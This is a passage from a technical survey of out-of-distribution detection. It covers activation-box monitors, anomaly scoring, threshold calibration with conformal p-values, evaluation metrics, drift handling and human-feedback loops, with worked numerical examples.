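A box depends only on the most extreme training points. If one corrupted image produces the activations (8, 3), the box grows from [0, 1] × [2, 5] to [0, 8] × [2, 5], eight times its original size. The one-class support vector machine is less vulnerable because ν lets it leave some training points outside the boundary. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that moving such a point slightly farther out, in the direction of w, leaves the plane unchanged.

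A basic box monitor also gives the developer no direct way to choose a false-alarm rate. Suppose that a box comes from n training inputs, and that a new normal input follows the same distribution. On any one neuron, the new activation is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order from lowest to highest. It falls outside the box only if it comes first or last, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). For d independent neurons, the false-alarm rate is therefore

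1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ

With 84 neurons, this gives a rate of 15% for 999 training inputs and 2.8% for 5,999. Real neurons are correlated, which usually lowers the rate, but the rate still depends on the amount of data and the number of neurons. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) enlarges the boxes by calculating, for each training image, how far each activation could move if every input value changed by up to Δ. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, the training values are x = 1 and y = 0.5, and Δ = 0.1, the monitor records the range from 1.2 to 1.8 instead of the single value 1.5. Repeating this through the layers guarantees that no input within Δ of a training image triggers a warning.

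On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. But some of the monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

### Turning a box into a score

A point gets the same verdict whether it lies just outside a box or far from it. The table scores four points against the box [0, 1] × [2, 5] in three possible ways. The last score, which Henzinger and colleagues propose for tuning their monitor, is how much the box would have to grow around its centre to include the point.

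| Activations | Verdict | Limits broken | Total distance outside | Enlargement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | Accept | 0 | 0 | None |
| (1.05, 3) | Reject | 1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| (0.5, 5.15) | Reject | 1 | 0.15 | 10% |
| (9, 30) | Reject | 2 | 33 | 1,667% |

All three scores rank (9, 30) as the most unusual point, but they differ on the two narrow misses. The total distance gives more weight to neurons with wide ranges, while the enlargement takes each neuron's range into account. Counting broken limits ignores the size of the deviation, so (1.05, 3) and (1000, 3) get the same score.

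The choice of score also affects the safety proof. If the detector accepts inputs that break one limit, it accepts (0.5, 1000). The output 2v₁ + v₂ is then 1,001, so the proof no longer holds. If the detector instead accepts inputs with a total distance of up to 0.1, the output can't exceed 7.2, which is still safe.

#### When grading helps

Every point inside the box still scores zero, which limits how much grading can improve the ranking. If a box rejects 60% of outliers and 10% of normal inputs, its verdicts have an AUROC of 75%, counting ties as half. Grading can change the order of an outlier and a normal input only when the box rejects both, which happens in 6% of such pairs. Since the 75% already includes half credit for these ties, grading can raise the AUROC by at most 3 percentage points.

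Grading can matter far more when the box is very tight. A box that rejects every outlier and 95% of normal inputs has an AUROC of 52.5%, but grading could raise this to 100% if every outlier scored higher than the rejected normal inputs. A score can therefore make a box useful even when its accept-or-reject verdicts are not.

### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) builds a full detector, BBAS, from such scores. BBAS monitors convolutional layers as well as the classifier's final features. For each channel, it records the lowest and highest activations and the share of positions with a positive activation. It clusters the training images of each class using only these shares, and draws a box around each cluster.

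Let φᵢ(x) be the i-th monitored quantity, and let L_{c,i} and U_{c,i} be its limits in cluster c. For class k, the two basic scores are

count(x, k) = min_c (number of i for which φᵢ(x) lies outside [L_{c,i}, U_{c,i}])

distance(x, k) = min_c Σᵢ max(L_{c,i} − φᵢ(x), φᵢ(x) − U_{c,i}, 0)

The minimum runs over the clusters of class k, so the score refers to the best-fitting box. The simple version of BBAS uses only the predicted class. An aggregated version averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

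S(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · score(x, k)

Suppose a classifier gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog, and the image breaks 2 limits for cats and 12 for dogs. The simple score is 2, while the aggregated score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.

These boxes are tight because each is based on few images. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images, so a CIFAR-100 class with 500 images gets 22 boxes, each based on about 23 images. By the earlier formula, a normal image from the same cluster has about an 8% chance of falling outside the range of any one quantity. With the 512 final features of a ResNet-18, it would fall outside about 43 ranges on average. A detector that rejects every image outside the box would therefore reject almost all normal images, but counting the ranges each image falls outside can still separate normal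 images from outliers if the count is much higher for outliers.

#### Which design choices matter

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the parts of the method and measured AUROC, using the count for the predicted class. The table shows the effect of monitoring more convolutional layers as well as the final features.

| Convolutional layers | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
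|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Last two | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Last four | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Using more layers helps with far-OOD images but makes near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-100. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images tend to share with the normal data, so limits on these layers' responses mostly add noise when detecting near-OOD images.

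Using all the recorded quantities together gave the best result in two of the four tests, while a single type of quantity did better in the other two. The choice of features for clustering changed AUROC by less than 1.5 percentage points. Using more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. This would be expected if the extremes of very small clusters are unreliable.

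#### Comparison with other detectors

The next table gives AUROC for both versions of the count and for several detectors from earlier sections. The ImageNet results use a ResNet-50 except in the last column, which uses the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
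| Softmax | 77.8% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 81.0% | 96.5% | 81.4% | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.4% | 80.2% | 90.2% | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.9% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| BBAS count, predicted class | 88.0% | 77.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| BBAS count, aggregated | 88.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 82.3% |

BBAS performs best on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and on near-OOD images for the transformer. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SCALE outperforms BBAS on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Aggregation helps most on ImageNet, where the classifier has 1,000 classes and its top prediction is less reliable for selecting the right boxes.

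Yahiaoui and colleagues say the distance is typically slightly stronger than the count. In their ResNet results for a single class, however, the count has the higher AUROC in five of eight comparisons, and the two never differ by more than 1.3 points. Knowing how many limits an input breaks therefore seems about as useful as knowing by how much it breaks them. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes an earlier monitor, from 2021, that also uses a count and raises a warning only when more than a set number of neurons leave their expected ranges.

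BBAS changes the monitored layers and the clustering as well as grading the output. The main comparisons don't include a detector that uses the same boxes for plain verdicts, so they don't show how much of the performance comes from grading. BBAS keeps most of the speed of box monitors. Building the CIFAR-100 detector took 60 seconds, 46 of which went into running the classifier, and computing the simple score for the whole test set took 0.8 seconds. But memory use now depends on the size of the training set, because the number of boxes grows with the square root of the number of images.

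### Is it better to learn a score or a verdict?

Outlier detection in databases went through a similar change. In the late 1990s, Knorr and Ng proposed a binary definition, under which a point is an outlier if too few others lie within a distance D of it. The local outlier factor (LOF), introduced in 2000, instead measures the degree to which a point is an outlier. It looks at the k nearest neighbours o of a point x and calculates

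reach(x, o) = max(distance from x to o, distance from o to its own k-th neighbour)

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the neighbours)

LOF(x) = (average density of the neighbours) / density(x)

An LOF near 1 means that x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings, and a much higher value marks an outlier. Suppose that the points of one cluster lie 0.1 apart along a line, those of another lie 2 apart, and a stray point lies 1 away from the end of the first cluster. The binary rule can reject the stray point for having no neighbours within D only if D is below 1, but then it also rejects the entire second cluster. With k = 2, LOF is 7 for the stray point and 1 for points well inside the second cluster.

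This example supports comparing points with their surroundings more than it supports using scores. A rule that rejects every point with LOF above 2 would work just as well here. The binary definition also relies on an implicit score, the number of points within D. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) draws a similar distinction between a method's "comparison scope", the data it compares a point with, and its "characterization scope", the data it uses to describe that point. LOF is local in both scopes.

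#### Vapnik's principle

The argument for learning a verdict directly rests on the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the one at hand. A verdict can be derived from a score, but not the reverse, so the verdict is easier to learn. Olteanu and colleagues conclude that, with the same data and computing power, a method that learns only verdicts should perform better. They reviewed 25 general surveys of the field and found that only the one by Ruff and colleagues interprets one-class methods this way.

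Schölkopf and colleagues add two arguments for learning a region instead of a density. First, some distributions have no density, for instance when all the data lie exactly on a line within a plane, but a region can still contain most of the data. Second, re-expressing the inputs changes their densities, the problem Le Lan and Dinh later analysed, but a region re-expressed in the same way still contains the same data points. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that the choice of representation still matters, because their method looks for a region that is small as measured by the kernel, and different kernels can lead to different regions.

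The principle is a good reason to concentrate on the boundary, but it doesn't rule out returning a score as well. A one-class support vector machine reaches its verdict by taking the sign of a number, so returning that number requires no extra computation. The number may be less reliable far from the boundary, though, because training fits the boundary for only one choice of ν. Moving the threshold afterwards generally doesn't produce the same region as retraining with a different ν.

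Olteanu and colleagues find verdicts appealing in theory but scores more convenient in practice. With scores, an organisation can match the number of alarms to the staff available to investigate them, and researchers can evaluate a detector at every threshold. A score also gives users at least a minimal explanation of a decision. But if a detector only ranks inputs, an analyst has to decide where in the list to stop, and may base that decision on workload or other reasons that nobody records. Olteanu and colleagues therefore regard choosing the threshold as part of fitting the model, a point they found in only two of the surveys.

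## How is a score turned into a decision, and what can be guaranteed?

Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. Developers can set it using only the scores of normal data, fit it to known outliers, or choose the one that minimizes expected loss. Each choice controls something different, and statisticians have proved guarantees for either false alarms or misses, but rarely for both.

### Three ways to set a threshold

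The simplest way to set a threshold needs only normal data. A developer scores 1,000 held-out normal inputs, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 950th lowest, so that about 95% of future normal inputs should pass. The inputs need to be held out because a network tends to fit its training data more closely than new data, which makes the training scores look too normal. This method controls how many normal inputs are rejected, but not how many outliers are accepted. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors set this way accept between 32% and 91% of outliers in OpenOOD tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

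The second method fits the threshold to known outliers, for instance by setting it where the share of normal inputs rejected equals the share of outliers accepted. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried both methods on two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, and used CIFAR-100 as the known outliers. SNGP combines features that preserve distances between inputs with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process.

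| Detector and threshold | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet missed | Scenes missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, accepts 95% of normal images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, fitted to CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, accepts 95% of normal images | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, fitted to CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

CIFAR-100 images are hard to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images, so fitting the threshold to them makes it strict. The strict threshold catches more of every kind of outlier but raises three to four times as many false alarms. Easier known outliers would have made the threshold looser. Fitting on outliers also makes the detector supervised.

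The third method starts from costs. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, rejecting an input is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being an outlier. In general, with outliers making up a share π of the inputs, the cheapest rule rejects x if

p_out(x)/p_in(x) > ((1 − π)/π) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The best-known rule of this kind deals with classification errors instead of outliers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits it to Chow, who published it in 1970. Say that a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Accepting an input then has an expected cost of 1 − maxₖ p(k | x), the chance that the most likely class is wrong, so Chow's rule rejects x if

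1 − maxₖ p(k | x) > c

With c = 0.2, it rejects every input whose most likely class has a probability below 80%. This is the softmax detector with a threshold derived from costs. It relies on the probabilities being accurate, which softmax outputs often aren't.

A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead count errors on labelled examples. For the five food photographs and five selfies used earlier, a threshold of 0.40 gave one false alarm and one miss, while 0.10 gave three false alarms and no misses. If both errors are equally bad, 0.40 is better (2 errors against 3). If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, 0.10 is better (a weighted total of 3 against 6). But half of those ten inputs are outliers, and the calculation changes when outliers are rare.

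### Why most alarms can be false

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs and catches 80 of the outliers raises 495 false alarms (5% of 9,900 normal inputs) and 80 correct ones. Only about 14% of its 575 alarms are right. Catching all 100 outliers would raise that share to only 17%. For half the alarms to be right with 80 outliers caught, the detector could wrongly reject at most 0.8% of normal inputs.

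If 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs were outliers, the same detector would raise 4,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would not change, because neither depends on how common outliers are. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead for this reason when one class is much more common than the other. Benchmarks make the problem easy to overlook. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) calls the share of outliers in the OpenOOD data it uses, more than half in some cases, unrealistically high.

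A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are correct. With 100 outliers in 10,000 inputs, the detector prevents 80 misses but raises 495 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 6.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true in a hospital but probably not in a photo-sorting program. Rejecting the flagged inputs raises the share of normal inputs among those accepted only from 99% to 99.8%.

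### Conformal p-values

Setting a threshold at a quantile of normal scores gives roughly the intended rate of false alarms. A conformal p-value makes this exact, in a sense that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, examine in detail. The developer trains the detector on one part of the normal data, then scores n further normal inputs, the calibration set. For a new input x, the detector counts how many calibration inputs score at least as high and computes

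p(x) = (1 + number of i with S(xᵢ) ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new input's score, the input's p-value is (1 + 9)/1000 = 0.01. A detector that is allowed to wrongly reject 1% of normal inputs rejects any input whose p-value is at most 0.01, so it rejects this one.

If x is normal, there are now 1,000 scores from normal inputs, including its own. If these inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. (This ignores ties, which can only make the test more cautious.) The p-value is at most 0.01 exactly when the new score is among the ten highest, which has probability 10/1000. The argument doesn't depend on what the data look like or how the detector computes its score.

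The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the calibration photographs all show daylight scenes and the system runs at night, the new inputs aren't exchangeable with the old ones, and the detector may reject far more than 1% of the new inputs. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, points to extensions for covariate shift, but a developer who uses them has to know or estimate how the inputs have changed.

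The guarantee also doesn't cover missed outliers. A detector that gives every input a random score has valid p-values, and at a cut-off of 0.01 it accepts 99% of outliers. A p-value is not the probability that an input is normal. Among 9,900 normal inputs, about 99 will have a p-value of 0.01 or less, so if the detector also catches 60 outliers at that cut-off, most of its alarms are false.

#### One calibration set

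The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. For a cut-off α, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Bates and colleagues use this result to show how much data a developer needs. With a cut-off of 10% and 100 calibration inputs, the true rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 inputs, it is very unlikely to exceed even 12%. Smaller cut-offs require more data, since at a cut-off of 1%, the true rate can still exceed 1.5% with 1,600 inputs.

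A company with only one calibration set may want a guarantee that applies to that set. Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising each p-value so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit for every cut-off at once. In one version with 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate at every threshold of the raw score, and the bound still holds if a developer looks at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

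#### Many inputs at once

Organisations that investigate alarms often care most about the share that are false, which was 86% in the example above. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the p-values of m new inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the first k inputs.

For example, if five inputs have p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure rejects the first three inputs. On average, at most a fraction α of the rejected inputs are normal if the p-values are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways.

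Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that, despite this kind of dependence, the limit on false alarms still holds as an average over calibration sets.

Other tests can raise too many false alarms. One is Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a version meant to raise false alarms in 5% of normal batches does so in about 20%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. Bates and colleagues provide a correction for the average rate.

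The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs many calibration inputs when outliers are rare. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. If α is 0.1 and there are 10,000 new inputs, the limit kα/m reaches 0.001 only at k = 100, so the procedure rejects either at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 calibration inputs, it can reject as few as 10. The guarantee doesn't cover how many outliers the procedure finds, so it still holds when the procedure rejects nothing.

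### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

AUROC is the share of outliers caught, averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. False-alarm rates above 10% have nine-tenths of the weight in this average, although few users could tolerate them. AUROC can therefore be misleading, as two hypothetical detectors show.

With detector A, half of the outliers score higher than every normal input, and the other half score just like normal inputs. With detector B, 10% of normal inputs score higher than every outlier, and all the outliers score higher than the remaining 90%.

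| Detector | AUROC | Outliers caught with 5% false alarms | Outliers caught with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 52.5% | 55% |
| B | 90% | 0% | 100% |

B has the higher AUROC, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it misses every outlier (an FPR95 of 100%), while A misses 47.5%. FPR95 describes only that one threshold, so it doesn't show that B catches every outlier at a 10% false-alarm rate.

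Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise two further objections. One is that benchmarks evaluate each outlier dataset separately, so AUROC summarises what a detector could achieve with a threshold suited to that dataset. A deployed detector uses one threshold for all inputs. With a threshold chosen for house numbers, ODIN rejects 18.5% of normal images and misses 18.5% of house numbers. With the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it misses 51% of house numbers but 4% of Tiny ImageNet images.

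The threshold for FPR95 as defined here depends only on normal data, so this problem doesn't arise. It does arise in the version that fixes the share of outliers caught, because that threshold changes with each outlier dataset.

The other objection is that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores of normal inputs and outliers are. If all normal inputs score below 0.50 and all outliers above 0.51, AUROC is 100%, but a small change in the threshold or the data could cause many errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve, AUTC. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. A detector that scores every normal input 0 and every outlier 1 gets an AUTC of 0, and a random one gets 0.5.

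The area under the false-alarm curve is equal to the average score of normal inputs, and the area under the miss curve is equal to one minus the average score of outliers. The formula therefore simplifies to

AUTC = ½ − ½ · (average outlier score − average normal score)

So AUTC measures only the gap between two averages. The food photographs and selfies have average scores of 0.25 and 0.61, which gives an AUTC of 0.32. If we halve every score and the threshold, the verdicts stay the same, but AUTC worsens to 0.41. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to such transformations and recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside it.

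Their own results show why that is necessary. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (26% against 34%, where lower is better), yet at a false-alarm rate of 5% it misses 14.1% of the images and ODIN misses only 4.3%. AUROC ranks the two correctly here, with 97.4% for SNGP and 99.1% for ODIN. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, which is an advantage for a developer who can choose a threshold afterwards.

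More recent work tends to evaluate the decision directly. Yamada and colleagues compare methods by how many normal inputs they accept while keeping misses under a set limit. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) focuses on whether the false-alarm rate stays where the developer set it, and does not claim a better AUROC.

### Rejecting outliers and likely errors together

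AUROC also ignores the classifier's own mistakes. A system that labels skin lesions should reject conditions that were not in its training data, as well as familiar ones that it will probably mislabel. Franc and colleagues worked out the best rule for doing both, assuming all the distributions are known.

Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier mislabels x if x is normal. A wrong label costs 1, rejecting a normal input costs ε₁, accepting an outlier costs ε₂ and rejecting an outlier costs ε₃. Outliers make up a share π of the inputs. Up to a common factor, the expected costs of the two decisions are

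accept: (1 − π) p_in(x) · r(x) + π p_out(x) · ε₂

reject: (1 − π) p_in(x) · ε₁ + π p_out(x) · ε₃

Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) and comparing them shows that the system should reject x if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · (π/(1 − π)) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > ε₁

Without outliers, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the classifier never makes mistakes, r(x) is zero and only the density ratio matters. Otherwise the rule adds the two terms. The table uses ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ = 5, ε₃ = 0 and 1% outliers, so the rule multiplies the density ratio by about 0.05.

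| Input | r(x) | p_out(x)/p_in(x) | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Accept |
| Blurred picture, cat or dog | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | Reject |
| Unknown animal that the classifier calls a cat | 0.02 | 10 | 0.53 | Reject |
| Unusual cat in poor light | 0.12 | 2 | 0.22 | Reject |

Neither term alone would have been enough to reject the last input. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score has the same form, r(x) plus a multiple of the density ratio, when the designer sets limits on error rates instead of setting costs. They therefore suggest adding two existing scores, one that detects classification errors well and one that detects outliers well.

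In an artificial example with known distributions, the detector had to accept at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The classifier's error rate on accepted normal inputs was 15.7% when the detector used only the density ratio and 13.3% when it also used r(x). With r(x) alone, no threshold met the limits. The density ratio alone had the highest possible AUROC, 88%, so the detector with the best AUROC did not give the lowest error rate.

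The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CIFAR-100 as outliers and 80% of normal images accepted, the error rate was 0.68% with the softmax score, 0.67% with nearest neighbours and 0.65% with both. With MNIST as the normal data and pictures of clothing as outliers, ReAct had a higher AUROC than either combination, although Franc and colleagues say that the combined scores consistently beat the others on all measures. The comparison also favours combined scores, because the evaluation method uses labelled outliers to choose the weight between the two scores. Setting that weight to zero leaves a single score, so a combination can hardly do worse than its parts on the data used for the choice.

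#### Plug-in estimators

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the same kind of rule and showed that the softmax score can fail completely as a substitute for it. In their example, all known classes are equally likely for every input. With four classes, the highest probability is then always 25%, whether the input is almost certainly normal or almost certainly an outlier, so a threshold on it accepts either every input or none.

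Two ways to fill in the unknown quantities were tested. The "black-box" version uses only normal data. It replaces the density ratio with an existing OOD score and combines that score with the softmax probability. The other version trains the network to estimate the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture of normal inputs and outliers. Both were compared mainly with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies two such scores instead of adding them.

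Each method's result is the area under a curve that plots the weighted error among accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected, so lower is better. An accepted outlier counted three times as much as a wrong label, and half of the test inputs were outliers. The two OOD scores in the table are the sum of the absolute feature values ("size") and how much of the features lies outside the main directions of the normal data ("residual").

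| Method | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, scenes | CIFAR-100, textures | ImageNet, scenes | ImageNet, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.350 | 0.227 | 0.220 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.211 | 0.219 |
| Black-box, size | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| Black-box, residual | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.191 | 0.252 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.259 | – | – |
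| Trained on a mixture | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, one of the black-box versions has the best result in all three columns. But the residual version is the worst method on textures, and on ImageNet the size version does worse than the plain softmax score on all eight outlier sets. A rule of the optimal form doesn't help if its estimate of the density ratio is poor. Narasimhan and colleagues also attribute the weak ImageNet results to ineffective OOD scores.

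The version trained on a mixture gave the best result on five of seven datasets when the mixture's outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, even though outliers made up only 10% of the mixture. The black-box versions usually did better when the mixture's outliers came from a different dataset, as in the table.

This dependence on outlier data is hard to avoid. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can learn the optimal joint rule from normal data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for OOD detection. *SCOD* also proposes learning the rule with the help of an unlabelled mixture.

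### When the threshold goes out of date

Conditions change after a detector goes into use. Hodge and colleagues mention camera mountings that wear out and start to vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers planned for. A threshold meant to limit false alarms no longer does so if the normal inputs change, and one meant to limit misses no longer does so if the outliers change.

Across 96 settings with images, text and documents, Balachandran found that thresholds meant to reject 10% of normal inputs rejected 19.4% on average. The main cause was a change in how widely the features varied, so correcting for a shift in their averages didn't help. Some of the gap may be avoidable, because the thresholds came from training data, and a threshold based on held-out data from the same period gave the intended 10%.

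#### Updating without labels

One response is to let the detector learn from the inputs it receives. Some detectors keep a collection of suspected outliers, add the most unusual inputs from each batch, and reject new inputs that resemble the collection. But if a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds normal inputs to the collection and becomes more likely to reject similar ones in the next batch.

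Balachandran models this feedback with a single number ρ, the share of the collection that is really normal. If the chance that the next addition is normal is a + bρ, the share settles at

ρ* = a/(1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. With a = 0.045 and b = 0.5, this is 9%. With the same a and b = 0.95, it is 90%. If b is 1 or more, the whole collection ends up normal. The values of b measured in the experiments were just below 1. When outliers were few and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the collection was normal, and AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points compared with the same detector left unchanged.

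Comparing each candidate with a fixed set of normal data instead of the growing collection breaks the loop. In Balachandran's tests, this kept the share of normal inputs in the collection below about 11%, but detection was no better than with a detector that never updates its score.

Updating only the threshold is more promising. If at most 100 of 1,000 recent inputs are outliers, at least 900 are normal. A detector that rejects the 90 highest-scoring inputs therefore rejects at most 10% of the normal ones, even if all 90 are normal. Balachandran's method estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers and adds a safety margin for small samples. In 1,695 tests with drift, it kept false alarms within the 10% limit, at 4.2% on average, and typically caught about two-thirds of the outliers that an ideal threshold would have caught.

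No method without labels can do much better in the worst case. For example, 1,000 inputs might include 50 outliers that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of normal inputs. That group contains 95 of the 950 normal inputs, so 145 inputs look suspicious. The detector would receive the same data if there were no outliers and the normal inputs had become more varied. All 1,000 inputs would then be normal, and it could reject at most 100 without exceeding its 10% limit. It must therefore also stop at 100 when the outliers are real. Since it can't tell them from the other suspicious inputs, it catches on average at most 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers.

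#### Feedback from people

Labels remove this ambiguity and make it possible to control misses. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) propose a system in which an expert examines every rejected input, as a doctor might examine every brain scan that the software declines to classify. The expert also examines a random sample of accepted inputs, because otherwise nobody would notice the misses.

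If the sample covers 20% of accepted inputs, each outlier found in it stands for five. If experts confirm 190 outliers among the rejected inputs and find 2 in the sample, the estimate is 10 misses out of 200 outliers, or 5%. The system chooses the most lenient threshold for which the estimated miss rate plus a margin for uncertainty stays below the limit. The margin is valid at all times and for all thresholds at once, so the system can update the threshold after every label.

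With high probability, this keeps the share of outliers accepted below the limit. Unlike a conformal p-value, it does not limit false alarms, so experts have to examine more inputs when the score is weak.

The system starts by sending every input to the experts, and this phase may last a long time. In simulations with a 5% limit on misses, finding a usable threshold took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were outliers and about 14,170 when 2.5% were. In both cases, and at the two outlier rates in between, the system needed to see roughly 354 outliers. At the 1% outlier rate of the earlier example, experts would therefore have to examine about 35,000 inputs before the system could accept any on its own. Even these figures rely on a smaller margin tuned in simulations, because the margin in the proof was too pessimistic for practical use.

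The guarantee also assumes that the outliers keep coming from the same distribution. A change in the normal inputs, or in how common outliers are, doesn't affect the share of outliers accepted at a given threshold. But when new kinds of outlier appear, old labels distort the estimate, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent outliers, for example the last 10,000. Using fewer outliers detects changes sooner but keeps the margin wider, so experts have to examine more normal inputs. For critical applications, they suggest starting from scratch after each detected change, with experts examining every input.

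ASAT, the method of Yamada and colleagues, updates the score as well. Once experts have found enough new outliers, ASAT trains a new scoring function to separate them from normal data. It keeps the new function only if it accepts clearly more normal inputs within the same limit on misses. This turns an unsupervised detector into a supervised one while it is in use, with the advantage that it learns from the outliers it actually encounters.

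Using the same outliers to train the score and to set the threshold would make the estimated miss rate too low. The proof therefore covers a version that sets the threshold using only outliers collected after the current score was trained. The proof also requires that the distributions don't change. When new kinds of outlier appear, the system can exceed its limit on misses until experts have labelled enough of them.

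## Do these distinctions still hold for large pretrained models?

The detectors described so far mostly learn what is normal from data collected for one task. A large pretrained model learns from an enormous collection of images or text before anyone chooses a task. A developer can then define the normal classes by naming them, and the classes treated as unknown may have appeared in the pretraining data.

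### Detecting outliers from class names

OpenAI's CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images, using contrastive learning to give each image a vector similar to its caption's. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's.

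Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this classifier into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). If sᵢ(x) is the cosine similarity between image x and the text for class i, the score is

S(x) = −maxᵢ [exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ)]

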